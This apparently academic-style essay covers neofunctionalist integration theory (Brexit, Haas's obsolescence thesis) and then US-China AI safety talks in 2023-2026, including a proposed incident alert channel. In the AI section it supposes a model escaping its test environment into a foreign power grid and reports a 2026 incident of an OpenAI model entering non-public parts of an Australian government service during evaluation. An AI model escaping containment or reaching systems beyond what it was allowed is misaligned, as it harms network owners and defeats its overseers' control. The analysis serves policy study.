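Britain voted to leave the EU on 23 June 2016, by 51.9 percent to 48.1, and left on 31 January 2020. Most of the warning signs had pointed to Greece, which stayed, but two also fit Britain. In 2013 it was one of only three members, along with Greece and Malta, that traded more goods outside the EU than inside it, and about 70 percent of Britons saw themselves as having only a national identity, the highest share among the fifteen older members. Greece and Malta both stayed, so the trade figures alone would have been a poor basis for a forecast.

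Brexit is a hard case for neofunctionalism, as Niemann and colleagues acknowledge. Early neofunctionalists had allowed for spillback in particular policy areas but had not foreseen that a member would leave. The functional pressures they described were all present. The EU took 43.4 percent of British exports in 2016 and supplied 53 percent of imports, and forecasters agreed that every form of exit would hurt trade with it, the hardest form most of all. The campaign to remain relied on these arguments, and its opponents dismissed them as "Project Fear".

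Niemann and colleagues give several reasons why the pressures had so little effect. Voters saw a polarised issue in emotional terms, campaigners encouraged them to distrust experts, and most of the press was hostile to the EU. Britain had opened its labour market early to workers from the countries that joined the EU in 2004, which made immigration an easy target. The European Commission, which neofunctionalists expected to campaign for integration, stayed in the background because many supporters of leaving saw it as part of the problem.

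They conclude that neofunctionalism still helps to explain Brexit. The theory correctly predicted that the costs of leaving would be considerable, but it explains the vote much less well. Only the point about immigration describes a side effect of integration of the kind that neofunctionalists study. The theory does not cover the press, the distrust of experts or the strength of national feeling, and these outweighed the forces it does cover.

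Later events fit the theory better. The costs did not stop Britain from leaving, but they limited how much cooperation it gave up. It signed a trade agreement with the EU in December 2020, accepted that many EU rules on goods would still apply in Northern Ireland, and rejoined the EU's main research programme in 2024. Leaving was spillback for Britain because both the range of common subjects and the authority of common institutions fell a long way, though not to their pre-1973 levels. The EU lost a member, but the remaining 27 kept their common powers and in 2020 even agreed to borrow jointly on a large scale to pay for recovery from the pandemic.

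Vollaard expected full exits from the EU to remain rare. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that a dissatisfied member can leave (exit), complain (voice) or put up with things out of attachment (loyalty). Leaving the EU is risky because no other system clearly offers more, while national elections give angry voters an easy way to complain. Most dissatisfied members therefore complain, or ignore a rule they dislike. Two rivals with no common institution, by contrast, have no loyalty to the arrangement, few ways to complain within it and often little to lose by leaving.

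### Does the word predict anything?

A sceptic can accept these descriptions and still object that "spillback" only labels a retreat after it has happened. On this view, calling growth in cooperation "spillover" and decline "spillback" doesn't help anyone predict when to expect either. Niemann and Schmitter report a similar complaint about the revised theory in general, which critics thought too indeterminate to give research a clear direction.

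Schmitter's points about young arrangements, unequal returns, weak ties and single defectors are predictions of when spillback is most likely, and some of them could prove wrong. Niemann later added that attachment to sovereignty and domestic limits on what a government can agree to also push cooperation towards standstill or retreat.

The cases partly support Schmitter's predictions. The two governments' 2024 talks on AI lapsed after one meeting, as expected of an arrangement in which nobody had invested much. The 45-year-old science agreement survived in a narrower form, helped by researchers who campaigned for it. Schmitter expected organised beneficiaries to hold governments back in this way. Britain fits the prediction about weak ties but not the one about age, since it had been a member for 43 years when it voted to leave. The prediction that a single member will defect is almost trivial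 when there are only two members.

The events of August 2022 are harder to reconcile with Schmitter's model. The maritime safety meetings went back to the 1990s and the climate working group was less than a year old, yet Beijing stopped both on the same day. Neither unfair returns nor the age of the arrangement explains this. A theory of cooperation cannot reasonably be expected to predict the date of Pelosi's flight. Predicting which channels a government is likely to suspend as a penalty is more feasible, but it would require knowing how much each government values a channel compared with the other government, and how easily it can stop and restart the channel. None of the ten variables in Schmitter's model measures either of these.

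## Haas's verdict that integration theory was obsolescent

In 1975 Ernst Haas published a short book called *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, and many readers thought he was declaring neofunctionalism dead. Ruggie and colleagues think the book made the approach almost impossible to take seriously, since few scholars would contradict the man who had invented it. Of the ten contributors to the main collection of integration theory in 1971, only one was still writing on the subject ten years later. Haas's claim was narrower than those readers thought, and he reached it in stages after a crisis in the European Economic Community.

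### De Gaulle and the Luxembourg compromise

The empty chair crisis of 1965–66 began over money for farmers. The Commission, under Walter Hallstein, proposed to fund the common farm policy from customs duties and import levies paid directly to the Community. It also wanted the European Parliament to have more say over the budget. This was the kind of package Haas had described, but de Gaulle wanted the farm money without the stronger institutions. When the deadline passed on 30 June 1965 without agreement, he withdrew his ministers from the Council. He also objected to the treaty's plan for the Council to decide more questions by majority vote from January 1966.

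The six governments settled the dispute in Luxembourg at the end of that month. They agreed that when a decision touched a member's very important interests, ministers would try to find a solution acceptable to all within a reasonable time. The French added that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement. Nobody amended the treaty, but for nearly twenty years ministers mostly avoided voting on contested matters.

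The crisis was not entirely evidence against neofunctionalism. French farm organisations campaigned against the boycott, and in December 1965 de Gaulle failed to win re-election in the first round. France ended the boycott within weeks. Haas (1976), in *Turbulent Fields and the Theory of Regional Integration*, observed that de Gaulle had threatened to block the others unless he got concessions, then lowered his demands and accepted compensation during long negotiations. Haas classed Harold Wilson's 1975 renegotiation of British membership the same way. On this reading, de Gaulle was bargaining hard within the Community rather than rejecting it.

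Ruggie and colleagues say the simple answer to why Haas lost faith in integration theory is de Gaulle. De Gaulle had stopped the Commission from gradually acquiring tasks and had tried to turn the Community into an instrument of French foreign policy. The second effort failed, but by the time this was clear, Haas was busy with research on global change.

At first Haas defended the theory by limiting it. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, traces this defence to the preface of the 1968 second edition of Haas's book on coal and steel. Haas regretted having left out national feeling, though he still thought that what people mean by "the nation" can change. He described de Gaulle as a kind of dramatic actor who had been absent when the Community began. He added that European societies had changed since 1951, so people's expectations could shift for reasons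 unrelated to the Community. He also confined the theory to industrialised countries with strong interest groups and parties, whose leaders compete under democratic rules.

### The self-criticism of 1970

In the article where he gave up his old definition of integration, Haas also identified a tension at the centre of his theory, as Rosamond explains. Spillover was supposed to make integration politically controversial, yet the theory relied on officials who muddled through from one small decision to the next. Once leaders and voters start arguing about where integration is going, officials can no longer do this unnoticed. Haas's remedy was to treat the end result as "putative", a possibility to investigate, and to accept that causes other than spillover might bring it about.

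Haas conceded little to his critics. He listed "high politics" among the "mythical animals" that scholars brought in whenever their standard variables failed, and preferred the German political scientist Karl Kaiser's suggestion that an issue is "high" only if the people involved treat it that way. Hansen (1969), in *Regional Integration*, had argued that Western Europe avoided quarrels over who gained most because market forces spread the benefits fairly evenly. Haas objected, pointing to the subsidies for miners, railways and farmers. In his view, governments had avoided such quarrels by negotiating package deals that protected these groups from the market. He still had confidence in that style of bargaining in 1970, but had lost much of it by 1975.

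### What was obsolete and what was obsolescent

Haas called integration theory obsolescent, which means going out of use, but later accounts blur this with obsolete, which means already out of use. Niemann and Schmitter write that he declared the theory "obsolete", and Cocks (1980), in *Towards a Marxist Theory of European Integration*, summarises Haas's 1975 book as holding that existing theory was obsolete as far as Europe was concerned. The title of his 1975 book uses the weaker word, and in his 1976 article he wrote, more cautiously still, that theories of regional integration "are becoming obsolescent". Scholars also disagree about when he made the declaration. Ruggie and colleagues count two declarations, in 1971 and 1975. Schmitter, one of those colleagues, had earlier also counted two, but dated them to 1975 and 2001.

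Haas explains his position most precisely in a footnote to the 1976 article, where he disagrees with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. They had proposed keeping what integration theory had taught about the politics of interdependent countries but dropping its concern with regions and final goals. Haas thought this concern was necessary for understanding integration and became obsolete only when events made the theory's assumptions less relevant. This had happened in Western Europe, where it no longer made sense to study governments as if they were moving toward a regional political community.

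Haas's verdict covered theories of regional integration in general, including neofunctionalism's rivals. But he did not withdraw his account of the earlier years, because he thought governments had behaved as the theories assumed until about 1968. He also wrote that integration theory "retains its relevance" for more restricted purposes. Nau (1979), in *From Integration to Interdependence*, a review of the 1975 book and several others, agreed that the theory was still useful wherever its bias towards regional institutions suited the case. It would suit a group of governments that really is trying to build common institutions.

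### Turbulence

Haas blamed the change on turbulence, a term he took from the organisation theorists Fred Emery and Eric Trist. A situation is turbulent when so many people are pursuing connected goals that nobody can tell what a decision will lead to. The Community's first tasks suited a customs union, in which governments cut tariffs and officials could see trade grow as a result. By the 1970s governments were more worried about problems such as energy and advanced technology, which tariff cuts did little to solve and which depended on what happened in the rest of the world.

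Haas called the result a crisis, by which he meant doubt that grows gradually rather than a sudden emergency. Decision-makers become unsure whether the causes and effects they know from experience still hold, which of their competing goals should come first, and what future they are working towards. In Schmitter's model, governments respond to a crisis by choosing a strategy, but in a turbulent situation they may not know which strategy would serve them.

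Ruggie and colleagues later treated "turbulence" as Haas's peculiar word for politicization. That reading fits the European Union of 2005, when voters and parties were arguing about integration, better than it fits Haas's 1976 text. There Haas was describing uncertainty among decision-makers, so a subject such as reactor research can be turbulent while the public ignores it.

Haas argued that turbulence had undermined three assumptions on which integration theories rested.

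### A definable end

Integration theorists had assumed that integration would end in a definable institutional pattern, such as a federation. Haas found that after 1968 the Community acquired new bodies without coming closer to any such pattern. In February 1974, for example, the Council of Ministers replaced two economic committees with a single Economic Policy Committee, chaired by the Commission, but a steering committee of the Council apparently kept competing with it. Heads of government had also begun to settle major questions at summit meetings, which the treaties did not provide for. Some, including Hallstein, thought the summits damaged integration, while other observers considered this mixture of institutions well suited to Europe and likely to last.

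Haas compared such an arrangement to what organisation theorists call a semi-lattice, in which offices overlap and may answer to several superiors instead of one, as in an ordinary hierarchy. In Schmitter's terms, much of this growth was spill-around. Ralf Dahrendorf, a German sociologist who served on the Commission, questioned whether a wider scope had to bring the increase in central power that the Commission was demanding.

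The new research committee, CREST, is a partial exception. It came from a plan by Dahrendorf that the Council adopted in January 1974, and its members were Commission representatives and the civil servants who made national research policy. They decided on the Community's research programme and reviewed the national programmes together. Unlike the junior officials on the previous committee, they could commit their governments. Level therefore rose a little, though national officials kept control.

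Haas's expectation that the Community would not arrive at a "final" set of institutions has held up well. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, describe today's EU as federal and "quasi-constitutional", with a single market and a monetary union. Its members still do not agree on what it should finally become. But this weakens neofunctionalism less than Haas implied, because a theorist can explain why governments take the next step without specifying an end point. Lindberg left the end point out of his definition in 1963, and Schmitter's seven outcomes do not require one.

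Nau reasonably objected to this defence that an approach meant to explain both integration and its opposite will probably explain neither. He took Lindberg and Scheingold's interest in disintegration as a sign that the approach was in decline. The danger is real, and Schmitter, for example, left the threshold between mild and severe unfairness undefined. But the danger comes from vague conditions, not the number of outcomes, since a doctor can predict both recovery and relapse if the symptoms that lead to each are clear.

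### Partners before outsiders

The theories also assumed that a member would favour its regional partners when ties with them conflicted with ties to outsiders. Haas's evidence against this came largely from trade. The Treaty of Rome provided for a common procedure, with the Commission as negotiator, but by the mid-1970s this procedure was breaking down. Several of the complex commercial agreements then being made with East European countries, Brazil and some Middle Eastern states were purely bilateral. France and Germany also agreed on joint measures against recession and inflation, including their aims and sequence, but they meant to coordinate these measures with American economic policy and with negotiations with poorer countries.

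The oil crisis is a clearer example. In November 1974 the United States and other oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members promised to share oil in an emergency. Eight of the nine Community members joined, but France refused and stayed out until 1992. On an urgent economic question, eight governments chose an arrangement with the United States and Japan over a common position with France.

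Other evidence points the opposite way. In February 1975 the nine members jointly signed the Lomé Convention with 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and promised to compensate them when their export earnings fell. Haas mentions this scheme as a possible case of unusually generous cooperation. Nau considers the Community's June 1971 decision to lower tariffs for developing countries an even earlier departure from the rule of favouring partners. But the members made that decision together, and officials in the Commission's external affairs department had considerable influence on it, much as a neofunctionalist would expect. In the 1975 book Haas admitted that the evidence on a common stance towards the outside world showed "ambivalence and lack of consistency".

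The assumption had probably never been true of every subject. The members had relied on the United States for their defence since before the Coal and Steel Community existed, yet they still integrated their economies. Schmitter had also predicted in 1969 that outsiders would push the members together. A customs union discriminates against other countries, so they would protest, and the members would need a common reply. In the 1970s outside pressure produced a common reply on tariffs but mostly separate replies on oil. Haas was right that governments did not always put the region first, but he presented evidence from only some subjects as a general change.

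### Small, separate steps

Haas's last assumption was that governments decide by disjointed incrementalism: officials deal with one problem at a time, make a small change, and leave the side effects for later. Spillover depends on this habit, because governments that foresaw every consequence of the first step might never take it. Haas thought a different way of deciding, which he called fragmented issue linkage, had begun to compete with it. In fragmented issue linkage, decision-makers suspect that several problems affect one another and try to handle some of them together, without an agreed theory of how everything fits.

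The Community's response to the oil shock illustrates the difference:

1. **Officials begin with separate routines.** Before 1973 the Community had rules on coal subsidies and on minimum oil stocks, and its atomic agency, Euratom, did research on reactors. These were largely separate lines of work.
2. **A shock exposes the connections.** Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Expensive oil used up foreign currency, pushed up other prices and threatened jobs, so energy policy now affected nearly every ministry.
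3. **Officials tie some of the problems together.** In February 1975 the Commission's president, François-Xavier Ortoli, proposed loans and grants for firms trying out new energy technologies, a European export bank and an institute for medium-term research. The export bank, for instance, could help members earn the currency they needed to pay for oil.
4. **They leave other connections alone.** Apart from more money for the European Social Fund, Ortoli said nothing about using public spending or interest rates at Community level to fight the recession, although these do much to determine how an economy absorbs such a shock.

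An official following the old habit would have revised the rule on oil stocks and waited to see what happened. A fully rational planner would have started from a single ranked list of goals and compared every means of reaching them. Ortoli's programme lies between the two, though Haas did not consider even this a pure case of fragmented issue linkage. He thought European leaders had lost faith in the established ways of making decisions but had not yet rethought their objectives, so they were linking issues without a deliberate strategy.

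Fragmented issue linkage also differs from the package deals of the 1960s. The subjects in a package deal can be unrelated, as long as every government gets something it wants. Ortoli's subjects belonged together because each affected the others, and some of the effects ran through countries outside the Community. Officials who think this way have less reason to assume that the solution must be European.

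This is the weakest of Haas's three points, because much of his evidence shows that the old habit survived. Encouraged by the 1972 Paris and 1973 Copenhagen summits, the Commission drew up broader packages, which Haas called "holistic", but national governments quickly took them apart.

The attempt at monetary union shows that governments still moved in small steps, but neofunctionalists could no longer count on those steps to add up to a stronger Community. The Community had common farm prices, which changes in exchange rates would upset. Many people therefore expected the farm policy to force members to fix their exchange rates, then coordinate their economic policies, and eventually form a monetary union. Nau cites the economist Loukas Tsoukalis, who pointed out that members could also solve the problem by giving up fixed rates. They did so, and kept the farm policy going with special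 exchange rates for agriculture, which they adjusted as needed. This was pure incrementalism, but it led away from integration. Euratom declined in a similar way, as governments gradually dismantled its research projects instead of closing it.

### What Haas put in its place

Instead of offering a new theory of integration, Haas wrote in 1975 that its study should be "included in and subordinated to the study of changing patterns of interdependence". Andrew Moravcsik, a leading critic of neofunctionalism, later quoted this sentence at the start of *The Choice for Europe*. Countries are interdependent when what happens in one seriously affects the others. They can become more interdependent without creating a common institution, so Haas considered integration the smaller subject.

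A researcher who follows this advice asks which problems governments have come to see as connected, which countries they need in order to deal with them, and whether they choose a regional body, a global one or several at once. These questions replace that of whether the Community is growing or shrinking. On energy in 1974, the answer to the last of the three might include the Commission, the International Energy Agency and a few bilateral contracts.

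The idea of issue linkage describes the 1970s better than the older theory does, but it predicts less. In 1952 a neofunctionalist could make the testable prediction that a common market in steel would create pressure for common rules on railway rates. Issue linkage offers no way to predict which issues governments will connect next. Cocks accepted that Haas had helped to explain why the Community stagnated, but complained that he did not explain why interdependence leads to integration in some periods and not in others. Ruggie and colleagues, who admired Haas, concede that his later work on global cooperation never produced a single definitive book. Mattli, who praises the early European studies, finds methodological flaws in some of the later theorising.

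### The revival after 1986

In February 1986 the members, by then twelve, signed the Single European Act. They committed to a market without internal barriers by the end of 1992 and agreed to pass most of the necessary laws by majority vote, which largely ended the practice of deciding by unanimity that had followed the Luxembourg compromise. The Act also gave the Community explicit powers over research and the environment. Both the scope and the level of integration had grown, and governments ratified the treaty easily.

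Neofunctionalists could explain this with their old mechanism. Members had abolished tariffs on each other's goods, but differing national standards and border checks still obstructed trade. Large firms campaigned to remove these barriers, and the Commission under Jacques Delors turned their demand into a programme. Interest in the theory revived in Europe, though not in the United States, and Ruggie et al. repeat a colleague's remark that Haas had been wrong about being wrong. Moravcsik gave most of the credit to the French, German and British governments, which had come to want similar economic policies. Haas answered in 2001 that Moravcsik's core assumptions were the same as his own.

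The Act contradicts Haas's second point most directly. European governments were worried about American and Japanese competition, a problem from outside the region, and they responded by strengthening the region. His first point is unaffected, because the Act did not settle what the Community would finally become. The Act even lends some support to his third point. The Commission listed nearly 300 measures in advance, with a common deadline, because it believed that removing a few barriers at a time would achieve little. This planned programme of connected decisions was closer to what Haas had looked for in the 1970s than to the disconnected steps of the original theory.

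The revival also did not restore neofunctionalism as a general theory. Rosamond notes that it did not answer the objection that spillover had occurred only in Europe. Haas defended the theory in 2001, much as Schmitter and Lefkofridi later would, by pointing out that Latin America had lacked the conditions he set out in 1968.

Haas returned to European integration in a 2001 essay and in an introduction, completed weeks before his death in 2003, to a new edition of *The Uniting of Europe*. He now described neofunctionalism as a "soft" form of rational choice, in which people pursue interests that come from their values and may rethink both if they fail. This brought him close to constructivists, who study how ideas and contact with others shape what governments want. Schmitter counts the 2001 essay as a second declaration of obsolescence, whereas Rosamond reads the last writings as an attempt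 to show that the theory was still useful. The introduction supports Rosamond's reading, since Haas used it to work out how neofunctionalism needed updating. Schmitter himself concluded in 2005 that a revised neofunctionalism might still be the best place to start.

### A regional theory and a global shock

One can also object that Haas chose a bad time to test his theory. Between 1971 and 1975 the United States ended the dollar's link to gold, the system of fixed exchange rates broke down, oil prices rose sharply and Western Europe fell into recession. Niemann and Schmitter point out that Haas seems to have assumed uninterrupted economic growth without saying so. If growth was a condition of the theory, the 1970s showed what happens without it, and a theory of regional cooperation cannot fairly be blamed for failing to foresee a war in the Middle East.

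Haas had two possible answers. He dated the change in governments' behaviour from 1968, several years before the oil shock, although much of his detailed evidence comes from 1974 and 1975. He also denied that the trouble was temporary, because he thought governments had discovered how closely their problems were connected with each other and with the rest of the world, and could not forget this when oil prices fell.

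Later events support the objection. World trade and finance bound countries together more tightly in the 1980s than in the 1970s, yet the Community integrated further. So interdependence cannot by itself explain why integration had stalled. Another of Haas's explanations fits both decades better. He wrote in 1975 that much of the disappointment came from "not allowing for the possibility that actors' motives change". Governments that had lost interest in common rules during a recession could regain it when they wanted a larger market. But Haas never specified when motives should change, so no one could have used this explanation in 1975 to predict the Single European Act.

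## What the United States and China have agreed on AI safety

The United States and China first signed a common statement on AI safety at a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to identify the risks and cooperate on research, but they accepted no obligations and created no common body. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that included the United States but not China agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its export controls on the advanced chips used to train AI models.

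Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed later that month to hold talks between their own governments. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. On the same day, the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods.

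The two presidents then agreed on one point of substance, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but neither promised to report on how it controls its weapons or to let anyone check. Within a month the United States had extended its chip export controls to advanced memory, and the two governments had left AI out of their renewed science agreement.

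The Geneva talks never had a second session. In July 2026, Reuters reported that a new round was coming and described it as the first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China under Donald Trump, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). By then, the two countries had gone more than two years without formal talks on the subject.

### The Beijing summit and the slow start

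In mid-May 2026, Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. After the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries had agreed to set up intergovernmental talks on AI. Nobody announced a date, an agenda or a list of participants.

The two governments described the summit as a whole quite differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine about how the two powers should get along. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Specialists in a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure how much the new channels for consultation would achieve, and one saw no major breakthrough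 on science and technology.

In May, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen weeks.

By July the Chinese had different priorities, analysts told Reuters. One was Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had not released to the general public and whose hacking ability worried Beijing. Beijing also wanted to know how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A person familiar with the preparations told Reuters that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle only basic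 terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Each government was also considering measures against the other's industry. Washington had identified DeepSeek (a leading Chinese AI developer), the memory chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other companies as security risks, but held off putting them on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions. Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models. Washington's restraint shows that the wish for good relations had some practical effect before the talks began, although it was protecting a trade truce as well as a dialogue on AI.

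### Accusations of copying

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the talks, the United States accused Chinese developers of copying American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its model Claude. In July, Bessent had told an interviewer that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and called this unacceptable.

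As the talks approached, Bessent, who was to lead the American side, was still warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Commentators in China were also distrustful. According to Asia Times (2026), they argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

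The dispute over copying makes safety cooperation harder. Officials who want to compare how they test models have to describe what the models can do and where they fail, and much of this information would also help a competitor. An American official who believes that Chinese companies are stealing from American ones has reason to disclose very little, even to a counterpart who sincerely wants to prevent accidents.

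### The New York talks

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. The agenda covered both AI and trade. The two men are their governments' main economic negotiators, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the delegations in Geneva.

The American side proposed what Bessent called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), quotes him as saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the two leading AI powers. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the two teams had discussed AI, but it gave no specifics and did not mention the proposal.

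Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving out the controls made agreement easier because neither side had to give anything up to get an alert system. It also meant that the talks did not address the policy that most affects how quickly China can develop AI, and that Chinese officials had complained about in Geneva.

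*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI safety despite the accusations of theft. Beijing accepted the alert proposal within days.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate lists of results instead of a joint statement. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), AI is the seventh of eight items, between police cooperation on drugs and the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The American list is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation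 On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
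| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The texts agree on the main points. Both provide for an AI Dialogue in which officials exchange views, and for an incident channel that the two governments have not yet built. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently count the New York talks as the first. The governments do not promise in either passage to limit, test or disclose anything.

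The most visible difference is the name. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has made "super intelligence" his administration's term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed the Chinese had agreed to use the term too. The Chinese text does not support this claim. The disagreement probably has little practical effect as long as both governments mean the same technology, but they published different names on the first weekend, and a channel for warnings needs a shared vocabulary.

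The White House wrote in September that the Dialogue had been established, but in a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the two countries as still establishing it (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Xinhua). The Chinese wording differed only slightly from the American, but it therefore described the status of the talks in September more accurately.

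Chinese officials later described the subject more broadly than their own list did. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This is close to what Bessent wanted in May, since misuse includes a criminal using a model for a cyberattack. But the published items do not mention non-state actors, and neither government has announced a joint measure against them.

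The Chinese list ends with a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The promise does not mention AI, but it could matter to AI safety because commanders would need to talk to each other, as well as to civilian officials, if an AI system caused damage that looked like a military attack. The Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the Chinese statement gave few details.

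Trump did not present any of this as a restraint on American companies. He said during the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson confirmed Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

### What the incident channel would need

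Journalists compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is helpful up to a point. Heads of government used the hotline to explain their own decisions, which they knew about. An AI incident is more likely to begin inside a company, and the government may be among the last to hear of it. Suppose that a model under test in one country escapes from its test environment and enters a power company's computers in the other. For a warning to arrive in time and do some good, several things have to happen:

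1. **The developer notices.** Its staff have to detect that the model has left the test environment and work out where it went.
2. **The developer tells its government.** It has to do so quickly, even though the news may damage its reputation or lead to a lawsuit.
3. **The government decides that the incident is serious enough.** Without an agreed threshold, officials may wait until they are certain, or send so many warnings that the other side stops reading them.
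4. **One office contacts another.** Each government needs a named office with staff on duty who can speak for it.
5. **The recipient believes the warning.** Its officials have to accept that the intrusion was an accident rather than an attack with a cover story.
6. **Both sides respond.** They need to know what technical details the sender will provide, and what the recipient will refrain from doing in the meantime.

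The September texts cover only the fourth step, and only as an intention. Berkowitz pointed out immediately that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

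An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set the threshold for an alert. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials could have argued that the harm was too small for an alert, but Chinese officials would probably have wanted to know at once about an American system inside a government network.

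Bessent's description of the channel also became narrower. In September he spoke of AI incidents that could threaten national security, whoever caused them. By November he described a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The narrower version is easier to build because each government reports on what it can investigate. But it leaves out incidents in third countries, and those in which criminals have altered a downloaded model and neither government knows whose it was.

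### Bessent's agenda of 10 November

The two governments were discussing in October whether to make cooperation on AI one of the results of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent set out the American expectations on 10 November in his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private body in New York that promotes contact between the countries. A Reuters report, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), lists three subjects:

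- The two sides would exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release.
- They would do the same for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.
- They would set up the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

Testing was the most substantial addition. In 2023 China did not join the agreement on government testing made at Bletchley, and the September texts do not mention the subject. But Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices. Two governments can tell each other how they test for hacking ability without running the same test or revealing how any particular model performed.

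The agenda was also an American one. Bessent introduced the first two subjects with "we also expect", and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list them. The Chinese may well have agreed in private, since Beijing had asked for technical discussions in July and wanted to know how Washington would control new models. Still, the only evidence that testing was on the common agenda is the US government's statement of what it expected.

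Bessent told the same audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China. Earlier controls had concentrated on shipments, which left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad and train their models remotely. The most advanced chip Chinese buyers could still obtain, with a licence, was Nvidia's H200. Bessent called it a second-tier product and said the Chinese had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own.

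The timing was bad for the leaders' meeting, which was three days away. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of spying for China, an accusation that China's foreign ministry called a smear. Beijing still went ahead with the meeting, whereas in August 2022 it had responded to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cutting eight channels of cooperation. In November 2026 Xi greeted Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

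### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to the military use of AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Reuters reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

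Bessent described the limit in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version would apply to a missile defence system that picks its own targets in a few seconds, or a drone that attacks after losing contact with its operator. The second would allow both if a human commander had ordered the offensive. Military planners would need to know which version the leaders had agreed to. "Involved" is also vague in both versions, since it could mean approving each strike or only being able to stop one.

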